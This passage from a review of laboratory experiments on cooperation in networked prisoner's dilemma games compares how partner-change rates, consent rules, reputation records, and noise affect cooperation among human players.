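| Wang and colleagues, original | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1 | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, harsher | 4 | −5 | 7 | −1 | 44% |

The students in Göttingen readily cut links with defectors, although they lost only 10 cents to a defector and could gain 25 from a cooperator. This does not necessarily contradict the explanation given by Wang and colleagues, because leaving a partner was the only way to get a new one in Göttingen. Students had three places to fill and received a replacement for every partner they left. Players in the experiment by Rand's group did not have to choose between cutting and adding either, since they could only accept or decline a change to the pair that the computer had picked. A cooperator has to compare the value of cutting a defector with the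 value of adding a cooperator only if both use up the same limited number of changes. This was the case in Wang's game until the network was almost complete. After that, cooperators more likely kept their links with defectors because cutting one saved only 1 point.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the outside option, because the harsher payoffs also changed the game. A player facing a defector now earned 4 points less by cooperating than by defecting, instead of 2 points less. Mutual defection became a loss, which can encourage cooperation even when nobody leaves. In Hauk's experiment, where players could refuse to play, cooperation was also much higher when players lost a point from mutual defection than when they earned one. A cleaner test would subtract 2 points from each of the original payoffs, giving 2, −3, 5 and −1. All incentives in a fixed network would stay the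 same, but cutting a link to a defector would now save a cooperator 3 points, more than the 2 she would gain from a new cooperative partner. If players still cut more links and cooperated more, only the comparison with having no link could explain it.

### A small pool of experienced players

Wang and colleagues ran 94 games with 2,256 places in total, but only 108 people took part, so each person played about 21 games on average. Some played once and others many times. Frequent players may have been unusually cooperative to begin with, or may have learned to play differently. Either would make the results less representative of people who are new to the game. Repeated participation also means that the data contain less independent evidence than 94 games with different players would.

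Wang and colleagues took two precautions. They ran the conditions in random order, so that experienced players would not be concentrated in some of them. They also fitted a statistical model that describes a player's average cooperation in one game as the sum of five parts:

- the effect of the condition
- the player's own tendency to cooperate
- whatever was peculiar to that game
- the effect of the number of games she had already played
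- random error

The model adjusted for differences between players. If one generous person played 50 games, her generosity would not be counted as an effect of the conditions in which she happened to play. The gains from changeable links remained significant after this adjustment, so they are unlikely to have arisen because more cooperative players were assigned to changeable networks more often.

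The correction cannot show how 94 groups of newcomers would have played. People who meet repeatedly in the same pool can also learn a shared way of playing, such as cooperating until a certain round, and a model with a separate tendency for each person does not capture this. The comparison between the two sets of payoffs is weaker than the comparisons within each set, because the games with the harsher payoffs came later and some of their players had already played with the original payoffs. There were also only 12 games across four conditions, or about three per condition.

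Mason, Suri and Watts, in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, later used the players' repeated participation to study how experience changes behaviour. They counted 109 games and 114 players, slightly more of each than the original article. Their models separated lasting differences between people from what each person learned across games. They found no significant evidence that people who went on to play many games had been more cooperative from the start.

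As players gained experience, they cooperated more in the early rounds with both sets of payoffs, and then switched to defection more abruptly. The switch moved forward towards round 5 of the 12 with the original payoffs, and back towards round 10 with the harsher ones. Mason and colleagues think that players learned to cooperate early to gain links and then to exploit them by defecting. Because this motive is selfish, the high cooperation in the early rounds is poor evidence that players cared about one another.

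How cooperation changed over the whole game is less certain. For the original payoffs, Mason and colleagues say in their introduction that cooperation increased with experience, but in their results that it slowly decreased, and the estimated effect was very small. For the harsher payoffs, they say players clearly became more cooperative, but the estimate for the whole game was not statistically significant. They also warn that the experiments were not designed to study learning, so their findings are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

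Experience had a different effect in a related game with fixed networks, in which players decided how many points to contribute to a common pool. Over 110 games, the probability that a player contributed more than half of her points in the first round fell from about 0.6 to about 0.3, whereas players who could change their links learned to start out more cooperatively. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain the gains in Wang's experiment. But among experienced players with the original payoffs, cooperation lasted less than half of the game, so being able to change partners did more to start cooperation than to sustain it.

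## The experiment of 2013, cooperation highest at an intermediate rate

By 2012, experiments had shown cooperation rising with how often people could change partners, either past a threshold or steadily with shrinking gains. None had shown cooperation falling at high rates, although some models predicted it, including a 2009 theoretical study co-written by Feng Fu in which very fast partner change harmed cooperation. In 2013, Shirado, Fu and two colleagues tested the whole range, from a fixed network to one in which every pair came up for review in every round.

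### Nine rates, from no pairs to every pair

The researchers recruited 1,529 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and let each play only once. They ran 90 groups, ten at each of nine updating rates: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of pairs per round. The groups averaged 17 players, and a fifth of all possible links existed at the start, so players began with about three partners on average.

The payoffs and the rule for changing links were the same as in Rand and colleagues' experiment. A cooperator gave up 50 points for each partner, and each partner received 100. When a pair came under review, one randomly chosen member decided alone whether the two would be linked. Everyone then learned how many others had cut or formed links with them.

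Players did not know the updating rate, but its effects were hard to miss. A group of 17 has 136 possible pairs, so each player made about eight link decisions per round at the 100% rate and about two every five rounds at the 5% rate. The game stopped without warning after 15 rounds.

The researchers kept only groups with more than ten people, in which over 75% of players stayed to the end and between 40% and 85% cooperated in the first round. This made the starting points similar, but the results provide little evidence about groups that begin with hardly any cooperation. The requirement that players stay probably did not favour some rates over others, because dropout was much the same at all rates except 0%, where it was lower.

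### How certain the peak is

Cooperation started at about 65% at every rate. It then declined visibly at 0%, 30% and 100%, but stayed fairly steady at 70%.

Shirado and colleagues compared all nine rates by estimating how fast the probability of cooperating changed from round to round, allowing for differences between people and between groups. They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of cooperating and the chance of defecting. All nine estimates lie between 0 and −0.25 per round, and the estimate for 70% is the highest, meaning cooperation fell most slowly at that rate. Small differences in slope add up over 15 rounds. If 65% of players cooperate in the first round, a slope of −0.05 leaves about 48% cooperating in the last round, a slope of −0.1 leaves 31%, and a slope of −0.2 leaves 10%.

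The exact position of the peak is uncertain. In the first round, before the rates could have any effect, cooperation already varied between groups with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two averages of ten groups each would typically differ by about 5 points by chance, so cooperation at neighbouring rates would need to differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance. Shirado and colleagues put more emphasis on the curve rising and then falling than on where it peaks.

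The fall in cooperation at high rates is harder to establish than the rise before it. Nishi, Shirado and Christakis (2015), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Fluidity Amplify Economic Growth and Mitigate Economic Inequality*, reanalysed the same 90 groups for the points players had accumulated by the end. Average wealth was highest at a rate of 70%, at 4,712 points including the 500 each player started with. Inequality was lowest at 80%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Because the data are the same, these results do not independently confirm the peak.

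Their analysis does help to judge the downturn. They fitted a curve in which wealth depends on the updating rate *w*, written as a number between 0 and 1:

wealth = constant + 5,102*w* − 2,736*w*².

The negative last term bends the curve downwards, but its standard error is 1,503, so it falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The fitted curve peaks at an updating rate of about 93%, and fitted wealth is about 135 points higher at 100% than at 70%. Wealth therefore rose clearly with the updating rate at first, but the curve offers little evidence that it fell again.

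This is weaker evidence against a fall in cooperation than it may seem. A curve this simple cannot rise for a long stretch and then drop sharply at the end, so it could miss a real drop. Wealth also depends on how many links players have, and networks fill up sooner at high rates, so players at 100% could earn well in the early rounds even if cooperation later declined.

### Collecting partners, then choosing them

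Early on, players wanted almost any partner. Even cooperators often linked to people who had just defected, although they lost 50 points a round on each such link. Shirado and colleagues presume that these cooperators hoped to convert the defectors. As players gained more links, they formed links with cooperators as readily as before, but turned down more defectors and cut more links with them.

In every condition with changeable links, the share of possible pairs that were linked rose from 20% to between 60% and 70% and then levelled off. This happened in the first round at updating rates of 90% and 100% but took until the ninth at 10%, so players spent more of the game adding partners when the rate was low.

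At low rates, players formed links between cooperators and defectors faster than they cut them. Cooperators had more and more defecting partners, and many began to defect. At rates between 70% and 90%, players cut these links faster than defectors could form new ones. At 100%, cooperators cut many links to defectors in the first few rounds but could not cut them fast enough afterwards, because defectors kept linking to them again.

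At the 100% rate, cooperators ran short of opportunities even though every pair came up in every round, because the computer let only one player in each pair decide. A cooperator had a 50% chance per round of deciding about a particular defector, and otherwise the defector decided. A defector whom a cooperator had just dropped could therefore return in the next round.

Losing partners to defection mattered because players reacted strongly to their partners' behaviour. Shirado and colleagues estimated the probability that a player switches her action when a share *m* of her partners cooperated in the previous round:

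- from cooperating to defecting: 1/(1 + exp(−2.06 + 4.94*m*))
- from defecting to cooperating: 1/(1 + exp(2.15 − 2.50*m*))

A cooperator is more likely than not to defect when fewer than 41.7% of her partners cooperate, whereas a defector is more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86% do.

Under these formulas, a small amount of sorting can determine whether cooperation grows or shrinks. Suppose 65% of a population cooperates and everyone has the same mix of partners. About 24% of the cooperators would then switch to defection and 37% of the defectors to cooperation. Out of 100 players, 16 would stop cooperating and 13 would start, so cooperation would shrink. If 75% of the cooperators' partners cooperated instead, and the defectors' partners stayed the same, only 10 or 11 players would stop cooperating while 13 would still start, so cooperation would grow.

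Some people defected throughout, however often others dropped them. Shirado and colleagues think that when players could change partners very often, defection spread from these people to conditional cooperators. They add that the results might have been different if players had been able to tell permanent defectors from those who defected in retaliation.

The re-attachment explanation fits the link counts, but those counts come from the same games in which cooperation fell. The researchers controlled the updating rate but did not separately control whether defectors could return. Causation could also run partly the other way, since a player who starts to defect turns all her links with cooperators into mixed links without anyone adding or cutting a link.

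### What consent to new links would change

In this game a defector needed nobody's permission to return. A simple calculation shows why Shirado and colleagues expected different results under mutual consent.

Suppose cooperators always cut or refuse links with defectors, while defectors always want links with cooperators. With one-sided choice, a mixed pair that comes up for review ends up linked only if the defector gets to decide. If links require consent from both players, no new mixed links form, and existing ones disappear as cooperators get the chance to cut them. The table shows the share of mixed pairs that are linked, starting from 20%.

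| Updating rate | One-sided choice, after one update | One-sided choice, after five updates | Consent, after one update | Consent, after five updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 19% | 15% |
| 30% | 29% | 45% | 17% | 9% |
| 70% | 41% | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Faster updating exposes cooperators to more defectors when one player can form a link alone, and to fewer when both must agree.

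The incentives differ just as much. With one-sided choice, a lone defector among cooperators eventually has links to half of them and earns 100 points from each, an average of 50 points per cooperator in the group. A cooperator in her place would earn the same, with links to all of them and 50 points from each. Changeable links thus remove the advantage of defecting but don't make cooperating more profitable, and raising the rate only removes that advantage sooner. With consent, the defector ends up with almost no partners and almost no income, while the cooperator still earns 50 points from each of the others.

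The calculation does not produce a peak, because faster updating also links cooperators to one another sooner. Cooperation can fall at 100% only if players depart from these strict rules, as they did in the experiment. Cooperators were least selective at first, often accepting defectors, and at 100% they made choices about everyone at that point. Under one of the copying rules in Takesue's simulations, cooperation also declined when updating was very fast, apparently because defectors found new cooperative partners.

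### Four experiments side by side

The payoffs in the table are listed in this order: both cooperate, cooperator with a defector, defector with a cooperator, both defect.

| | Fehl and colleagues | Rand and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shirado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for new links | Computer replaces each lost partner | One of the two decides alone | Both must agree | One of the two decides alone |
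| Who picks the pair | Players choose whom to leave, computer picks the replacement | Computer | Players | Computer |
| Payoffs | 25, −10, 40, 0 | 50, −50, 100, 0 | 4, −1, 7, 1 or 4, −5, 7, −1 | 50, −50, 100, 0 |
| Actions | Separate for each partner | Same for all partners | Same for all partners | Same for all partners |
| Length | 30 rounds, not announced | About 5 rounds on average, random end | 12 rounds, announced | 15 rounds, not announced |
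| Information | How each partner had acted towards the player | The other's last action | Everyone's last five actions | The other's last action |
| Rates tested | Every link, every round | 10% and 30% of pairs | From one change per game to 23 per round | Nine rates from 0 to 100% of pairs |
| Finding on frequency | None, as only one rate | Cooperation held up at 30% but not at 10% | Steady gains that levelled off | Highest at 70%, lower at 100% |

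At a rate of 30%, the two experiments with the same payoffs and link rule had different results. According to Jordan and colleagues, cooperation stayed stable over time in the earlier one but declined in the later one. A likely reason is that the earlier games were shorter, which makes a slow decline easy to miss. With a slope of −0.1, cooperation would fall from 65% to only about 55% by the fifth round, when the earlier games had on average ended, and to 31% by round 15.

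The disagreement about very high rates is between Shirado and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. In Wang's game, cooperation came close to 100% even with 23 changes per round, the setting most like the 100% condition. The payoffs are probably not the main reason, since those games used the harsher set, in which defecting partners hurt a cooperator about as much, relative to what she gains from other cooperators, as in Shirado's game. But the experiments also differed in four other ways that could matter:

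- Consent kept defectors from returning to cooperators who had dropped them.
- Players chose whom to approach or leave, so a cooperator never had to wait for the computer to give her the decision.
- Players saw up to five past actions instead of one.
- Many players took part in several games and could learn how to play, which Shirado and colleagues ruled out by admitting each person only once.

Free choice of partners matters most when players can make few changes. Consent is a more likely explanation than free choice for why cooperation did not fall at high rates, because it directly prevents the re-attachment that Shirado and colleagues think caused the decline in their own game.

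None of these experiments changed the consent rule while keeping everything else the same. Gallo and colleagues combined consent with pairs picked by the computer and found only a slight, statistically insignificant gain from faster updating. But their fast rate was 50%, below the range in which cooperation declined in the 2013 experiment. A direct test would repeat that experiment at 70% and 100%, with and without consent. If re-attachment causes the decline, cooperation at 100% should be lower than at 70% only in the groups without consent.

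## Experiments from 2013 on, what makes changeable links work

Players with changeable links may cooperate because they fear losing partners or because they hope to win new ones. They may also do better without changing their own behaviour, if cooperators leave defectors and stay with one another. They may need to see records of past actions for any of this to work. The experiments of 2011 and 2012 could not separate these explanations, because players could lose partners, gain partners and sort themselves at the same time. Later experimenters mostly restricted one part of partner choice and measured the effect on cooperation.

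### The threat of losing a partner

If the threat of leaving is enough to sustain cooperation, it should stay high even when people rarely leave. Bednarik, Fehl and Semmann (2014) tested this by putting a price on new partners. They had 400 students in Göttingen play under the rules of Fehl's earlier experiment, with 30 rounds, groups of ten and up to three partners each. Ten groups kept a fixed network. In the other 30 groups, students could leave any partner after any round for free, and a replacement cost nothing, 10 cents or 50 cents, depending on the group. A student who did not pay kept an empty place, which earned nothing.

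At a price of 50 cents, students broke only 2.5% of their links per round, yet they cooperated 20% more than students in the fixed networks. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the three prices. Students almost never broke a link after both had cooperated. At 50 cents, they did so after one of 4,706 such outcomes.

A price on new partners discourages leaving, but it also makes defecting less attractive. Suppose a student defects against every new partner, loses that partner at once and buys another who cooperates. She earns 40 cents minus the price each round, compared with 25 cents if she and one partner stay together and cooperate. If new partners are free she makes 40 cents, and at 10 cents each she still makes 30, but at 50 cents she loses 10. Any price above 15 cents makes this strategy less profitable than staying, so the high price works much like the wasteful gift in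 the theory of new partnerships.

This cannot explain why cooperation was also high when new partners cost 10 cents. Students seem to have retaliated more at that price. When they stayed linked to a defector, they defected in 75% of cases, compared with 65% when new partners were free.

Although the network was nearly frozen, the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the threat. At 2.5% per round, a network of 15 links would still have about 11 breaks over the game, most of them early, so cooperators had some chance to link up with each other. The students also took part in two waves, in 2009 and 2012. The groups with fixed networks and with free partners match Fehl's earlier experiment in design and number, so they are probably the same groups. In that case, the researchers tested the prices on different students three years later.

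Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, asked whether the option to leave some partners changes how people treat partners they cannot leave. They had 334 students play in 20 groups of 12 to 24. Cooperating cost 50 points and gave the partner 100, and players chose separately for each partner. Every group played 12 rounds in each of three networks, in random order. In one network all links were fixed, and in another all were changeable. In the third, a random half of the links were changeable, and players knew which ones. After every third round, a player could drop one changeable partner and propose a link to someone else, who could refuse. In half the groups, players choosing a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated.

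The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last three rounds.

| Network | No records | Records when choosing a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| All links changeable | 92% | 98% |
| About half changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All links fixed | 70% | 73% |

In the mixed networks, players cooperated 88.5% of the time on changeable links and 81.1% on fixed ones. Cooperation on the fixed links was still significantly higher than in the fully fixed networks. Players could not drop a fixed link, so neither the threat of leaving nor sorting can have acted on it directly. The gain on fixed links was about as large in groups without records, so it probably didn't come from players treating fixed partners well to earn a good record.

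Harrell and colleagues conclude that cooperation spills over from changeable links to fixed ones. In the round after a chance to change links, players cooperated more on both kinds. Players who had just lost a partner also became more cooperative towards everyone, with about 2.8 times the odds of cooperating (p = 0.04). The effect lasted only one round, so people may need reminders that they can lose partners. How often players can change links might therefore affect how they treat even partners who cannot leave.

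Because every group played all three networks, habits from the changeable networks could have carried over into the fixed ones. That would have narrowed the gap between them, so the real difference may be larger.

An experiment described by Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* isolates the threat of losing links more strictly, because players could lose links but never form new ones. One player at a time chose between doing a partner a favour and deleting the link between them. Suppose a favour costs 3 points and keeping a link is worth 2 points over the rest of the game. A player with a single link will refuse. But if Ann, Ben and Cal are all linked and Ann refuses Ben, she has only her link to Cal left, so she will refuse Cal too. She would lose both links, worth 4 points together, so she does better to help Ben.

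Participants deleted fewer links in networks where such chain reactions make every refusal unprofitable, and fewest where the consequences of one refusal were easiest to work out. In the first part of the experiment, the network made no significant difference, and people's general generosity best predicted whether they cut links. After participants practised against computer players, the network affected whether they cut links, and their generosity no longer predicted it. People may therefore need experience before the threat of losing partners affects them, so the effects may be weaker in short games with newcomers.

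### Attracting new partners

Jordan and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment by Rand's group, looking for signs that players cooperated to win partners. The more new partners a defector had gained in the previous round, the less her decision to switch to cooperation depended on what her current partners were doing. The number of partners she had lost had no such effect.

The influence of current partners also grew during the game. In the quickly updated networks, a defector whose partners all cooperated had an estimated 1.5 times the odds of switching to cooperation in round 2 as one whose partners all defected. By round 5, when players were forming few new links, the ratio was about five. Many defectors therefore seem to have switched early on with future partners in mind. These estimates rest on 299 decisions, and the researchers did not control who gained partners, so players who attracted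 many partners may have differed in other ways.

The prospect of gaining new partners did less to keep cooperators cooperating when many of their partners defected. Jordan and colleagues suggest this is because people dislike being exploited and do not want to wait for a chance to cut the link.

Attraction also weakens when few new partners are left to gain, which may be one reason defection spread in Wang's experiment once almost everyone was linked to everyone else.

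Changeable links can also raise cooperation without cooperators attracting new partners. In the Göttingen experiment, the computer assigned new partners at random, and players usually knew nothing about the person they were joining. Cooperation still rose well above its level in fixed networks.

### Sorting and the kind of people who play

A selfish person has reason to cooperate if doing so attracts or keeps profitable partners. To see whether changeable links work on such people, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, surveyed people about four weeks before the experiment and classified them as prosocial, meaning that they care about others' outcomes as well as their own, or as egoists. They then placed 360 of them in groups of 12 that were all prosocial, all egoist or half and half.

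Every group played 12 rounds in a fixed network and 12 in a changeable one, in random order and with Wang's original payoffs. Players started with three partners and could act differently towards each. After every round in the changeable network, a player could drop one partner. She then got a random replacement she had never met, but the player she dropped did not get one. Players saw nothing of a new partner's past, so they could not pick good partners or attract them with a good record.

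In Melamed's experiment, changeable links raised cooperation significantly only among prosocial players, whose odds of cooperating were about 2.7 times as high as in fixed networks. Egoists' odds were about 1.9 times as high in uniform groups and 1.8 times as high in mixed ones, but neither increase was statistically significant. These estimates are still positive and not much smaller, so the experiment is better evidence that prosocial players respond than that egoists do not. Egoists might also respond more with experience. Mason and colleagues thought that experienced players in Wang's experiment had learned to cooperate early for selfish reasons, whereas Melamed's participants played only one game with changeable links.

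In the mixed groups, players sorted themselves just by leaving partners. They dropped defectors more often than cooperators (41% against 15%). By the end, prosocial players had on average about half a partner more than at the start, and egoists had about a third of a partner fewer. A larger share of prosocial players' partners were also prosocial.

Sorting prosocial people from selfish ones cannot be the whole explanation, because changeable links also raised cooperation in groups where everyone was prosocial. Melamed and colleagues attribute the lower cooperation in fixed networks to distrust. A well-meaning player who defects once, for fear of being exploited, provokes a defection in return, and the two can get stuck defecting against each other. Among prosocial players, this was 75% less likely when players could leave. Prosocial players also earned more with changeable links than with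 fixed ones, by about 4 points per round in all-prosocial groups and about 2 in mixed groups.

People also sort themselves by traits unrelated to cooperation. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020), in *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, found that people's preference for partners like themselves raised cooperation and made networks more clustered. It also divided the groups, so cooperation within a group can mean fewer links between groups.

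### Records of past actions

In most experiments with changeable links, players could see some of what others had done. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues argued in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015) that this information might be responsible for the gains in cooperation. In their experiment, 243 people played 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. In every round, players could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones, which needed the other player's consent. A cooperator earned 7 points from each cooperating partner and a defector earned 10, while neither earned anything from a defecting partner. Depending on the session, players saw none, one, three or five of everyone's past actions.

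Cooperation lasted only when players could see past actions. With longer records, links between players lasted longer and cooperators were more likely to link with each other. Players seemed to judge one another by a weighted average of how often a player had cooperated and that player's last action.

Gallo and Yan (2015) varied how much players knew about each other's past actions. According to a PsyPost news report, *cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*, they recruited 364 people on Mechanical Turk to form links and then decide whether to contribute to a common good. Cooperation was almost twice as high when players could see everyone's past actions as when they saw only those of their direct partners.

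*Know Thy Neighbor* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2014) varied the price of information about possible partners. Players started with four partners each and took the same action towards all of them. After each round, a player could cut one link to a cooperator, cut one link to a defector, or ask for a random new partner. Anyone who received a request could learn the other player's last action before accepting or refusing. This information was free in some groups, and in others it cost either about half or nearly all of what a player earned from a cooperating partner in a round.

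Cooperation started just below 50% at all three prices for information. In the last round it was about 80% when information was free, 55% at the low price and 35% at the high one. Cooperators checked 95% of candidates when it cost nothing but only about 60% at the high price, so they could link to defectors without knowing it. At the low price, some groups ended up mostly cooperating and others mostly defecting. The whole experiment had only 12 runs, so the averages at that price depend heavily on how a few groups turned out.

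*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, which reports on the largest experiment, found instead that players' records influenced whom people chose as partners but not how much they cooperated. The 2,675 participants played in fixed or changeable networks that were clustered or random at the start, with different amounts of information about one another. With changeable links, cooperation was very high even when players had no records of one another, and further conditions confirmed this.

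Records also seem to have added little in Harrell and colleagues' experiment. Groups with records cooperated 6 points more in the fully changeable networks and 4 points more in the mixed ones. But these groups also cooperated 3 points more in the fixed networks, where nobody saw records. After subtracting that difference, the gain from records was 1 to 3 points.

Part of the disagreement may come from what players knew about their existing partners. In Cuesta and colleagues' sessions without records, players learned how many of their partners had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not tell whom to leave. In the experiments by Melamed and his co-workers, players could drop partners who had defected, and the records covered only strangers. Changeable links probably help only if people know which partner has defected. Whether people also need to know about strangers is a separate question.

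This does not account for the results of Gallo and Yan or of *Know Thy Neighbor*, where players could respond to defecting partners and still cooperated less when strangers' behaviour was hidden or expensive to check. Some of the difference may come from how much harm a bad stranger can do. In *Know Thy Neighbor*, a player could make only one link change per round and could retaliate only by defecting against everyone, so choosing a bad partner was costly. Harrell's players could defect against the newcomer alone. If this explanation is right, records of strangers should matter less when players can treat each partner separately or drop a new partner quickly. It may not fit the largest experiment, though, where separate actions seem to have been an exception to the usual rule of one action for all.

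Records do little to raise cooperation when players cannot choose their partners. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Players who saw the outcomes of all games in their group cooperated about as much as those who saw only the outcomes of their own. Duffy and Ochs also found little cooperation in random pairs, even when people knew what a new partner had just done. Records thus appear to work mainly by helping people choose whom to approach and whom to avoid.

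Reputation records have a less predictable effect on payoff inequality. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (2021) describes an earlier analysis of data from nine experiments, in which records increased inequality in some cases, reduced it in others, and sometimes hardly changed it.

### When fixed networks do as well

The benefit of changeable links depends on how badly cooperation does without them. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014), Rand and three co-authors tested a rule from evolutionary theory for when cooperation lasts in a fixed network. Suppose cooperating costs *c* for each neighbour and gives each neighbour *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbours. Cooperation should last if

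*b*/*c* > *k*.

A cooperator pays *kc* in total and receives *b* from every neighbour who cooperates. If the rule holds, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour covers her costs. The theory assumes players who copy neighbours with higher earnings.

In the laboratory, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on a ring, each with two neighbours and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and fell when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. They then recruited 1,163 people online and tested every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a benefit of two, four or six times the cost. Each combination had four sessions of 15 rounds. In the three combinations that satisfied the rule, where the benefit ratio was greater than the number of neighbours, cooperation stopped falling after the first half of the rounds. It kept falling in the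 other six, including those where the two numbers were equal.

Where the rule held, cooperators formed clusters on the ring and earned about as much as defectors. Cooperation depended on how the benefit compared with the number of neighbours, not just on how large it was. People surrounded by cooperators were also less likely to start defecting for no apparent reason (5% of the time instead of 14%).

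The rule can also be applied to other prisoner's dilemmas. If *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector, the ratio to compare with *k* is

(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*) / (*P* + *T* − *R* − *S*).

With the payoffs from the running example, this gives 16/4 = 4, so cooperation should last in a fixed network if each player has at most three neighbours. The table shows the formula applied to experiments that compared changeable networks with fixed ones.

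| Experiment | Benefit ratio | Neighbours at the start | Actions | Cooperation in fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehl and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Separate | 48%, against 73% with changeable links |
| Rand and colleagues (2011) | 2 | 3 to 4 | Same for all | Declined, but held up with fast updating |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.2 or 2.4 | 5 | Same for all | Declined, but lasted longer with changeable links |
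| Melamed and colleagues | 2.2 | 3 | Separate | Lower, significantly so only for prosocial players |
| Harrell and colleagues | 2 | 4.4 | Separate | 70–73%, against 92–98% with changeable links |

The benefit-to-cost ratio did not exceed the number of neighbours in any of these experiments, so the researchers compared changeable links with fixed networks in which the rule predicts that cooperation will fail. The advantage of changeable links might be much smaller with two neighbours and a benefit of six times the cost, though high cooperation in a fixed network could still leave room for improvement. The rule is less certain to apply to the three experiments in which players chose a separate action for each neighbour, because the theory assumes that players treat all neighbours alike.

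Fixed networks may also produce as much cooperation as changeable ones when players can choose a separate action toward each partner. In one condition of *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, players in fixed networks had this choice, and they cooperated as much as players with changeable links. They could defect against a defector without harming anyone else, so they had less need to change partners.

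However, changeable links did better in all three experiments in the table with separate actions, two of which came from the same researchers as the largest experiment. The starting networks could be one reason for the conflict. In the largest experiment, cooperation in fixed networks was higher when a player's partners were also linked to one another. Harrell's networks were random, and in Göttingen no two partners of the same student were linked at the start. The participants also differed. Harrell's were students who played all three kinds of network in one sitting, and the others were online workers. No experiment has tested either explanation directly. On the present evidence, separate actions probably shrink the advantage of changeable links but do not reliably remove it.

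### Moving away instead of choosing partners

People can also change partners by moving somewhere else. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) placed 20 players on a grid of 64 cells. In each round, players chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them, and could then move to an empty cell next to their own. Two neighbours earned 6 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected, while a defector earned 8 from a cooperator, who got nothing.

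About 40% of players cooperated at first, and the share then settled at about 20%, much as in earlier experiments on fixed grids. Small clusters of cooperators formed repeatedly, but defectors moved in next to them. After a few rounds, the cooperators at the edge left or began to defect.

Moving gives people much less control than cutting a link does. A cooperator who moves away from a defector also leaves the cooperators beside her, and she cannot refuse a defector who follows. Players did not know who, if anyone, they would meet in their new position, and they could not recognise one another. A cooperator also had little to gain from leaving a defector, because a defector next to her gave her a payoff of zero, the same as an empty cell.

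Crowding may also have made cooperation harder to sustain. Players had 2.4 neighbours on average at the start and about four later, because both cooperators and defectors moved towards others. Under the formula for fixed networks, cooperation can last with these payoffs only if players have fewer than three neighbours on average, so the players started below the limit and then moved above it.

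## Noise between two fixed partners

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the computer carried out each action as the player had chosen it, so a defection was always deliberate. Outside the laboratory, people often can't be sure that a failure to cooperate was deliberate, for example when a colleague says she was too ill to help. Researchers model this uncertainty with noise, a known chance that the computer reverses a player's choice. The partner sees only the resulting action.

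### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Ann and Ben stay together for many rounds. In round 2, the computer turns Ben's cooperation into a defection. The table shows what happens next if both play tit-for-tat, and if both play tit-for-two-tats. A tit-for-two-tats player defects only after the other has defected twice in a row.

| Round | Ann, tit-for-tat | Ben, tit-for-tat | Ann, tit-for-two-tats | Ben, tit-for-two-tats |
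|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Defects by mistake |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With tit-for-tat, Ann retaliates in round 3 while Ben copies her earlier cooperation, and they then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. If that player cooperates by mistake, both cooperate again, but if that player defects by mistake, both defect until the next mistake.

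In an endless game, two tit-for-tat players therefore spend equal time in all four combinations of actions, however rare mistakes are. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the players' average payoff as a quarter of the sum of the four payoffs. With the payoffs from the running example, this is (3 − 5 + 5 − 3)/4 = 0, which is what Ann and Ben would earn without a link.

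Grim trigger does even worse, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each action has a 1/8 chance of being a mistake, at least one player makes a mistake in 23% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about four rounds on average.

Tit-for-two-tats limits the damage from a mistake to the round in which it happens, unless the same player's action goes wrong twice in a row. At an error rate of 1/8, two players who follow it earn about 2.15 points a round each in an endless game, compared with 2.25 for two players who always try to cooperate. But a partner can exploit the strategy by deliberately defecting every second round. The partner then earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while Ann, if she follows tit-for-two-tats, averages −1.

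*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares three other remedies. A generous player sometimes cooperates after her partner defects. A contrite player does not retaliate when her partner punishes her for defecting by mistake. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift repeats her last action if it earned a high payoff and changes it if it did not. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then both cooperate again. In the evolutionary model of Imhof and colleagues, win-stay, lose-shift took over in competition with tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection when the benefit of cooperating was more than twice its cost. Below that ratio, constant defection took over.

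### What people did when one action in eight went wrong

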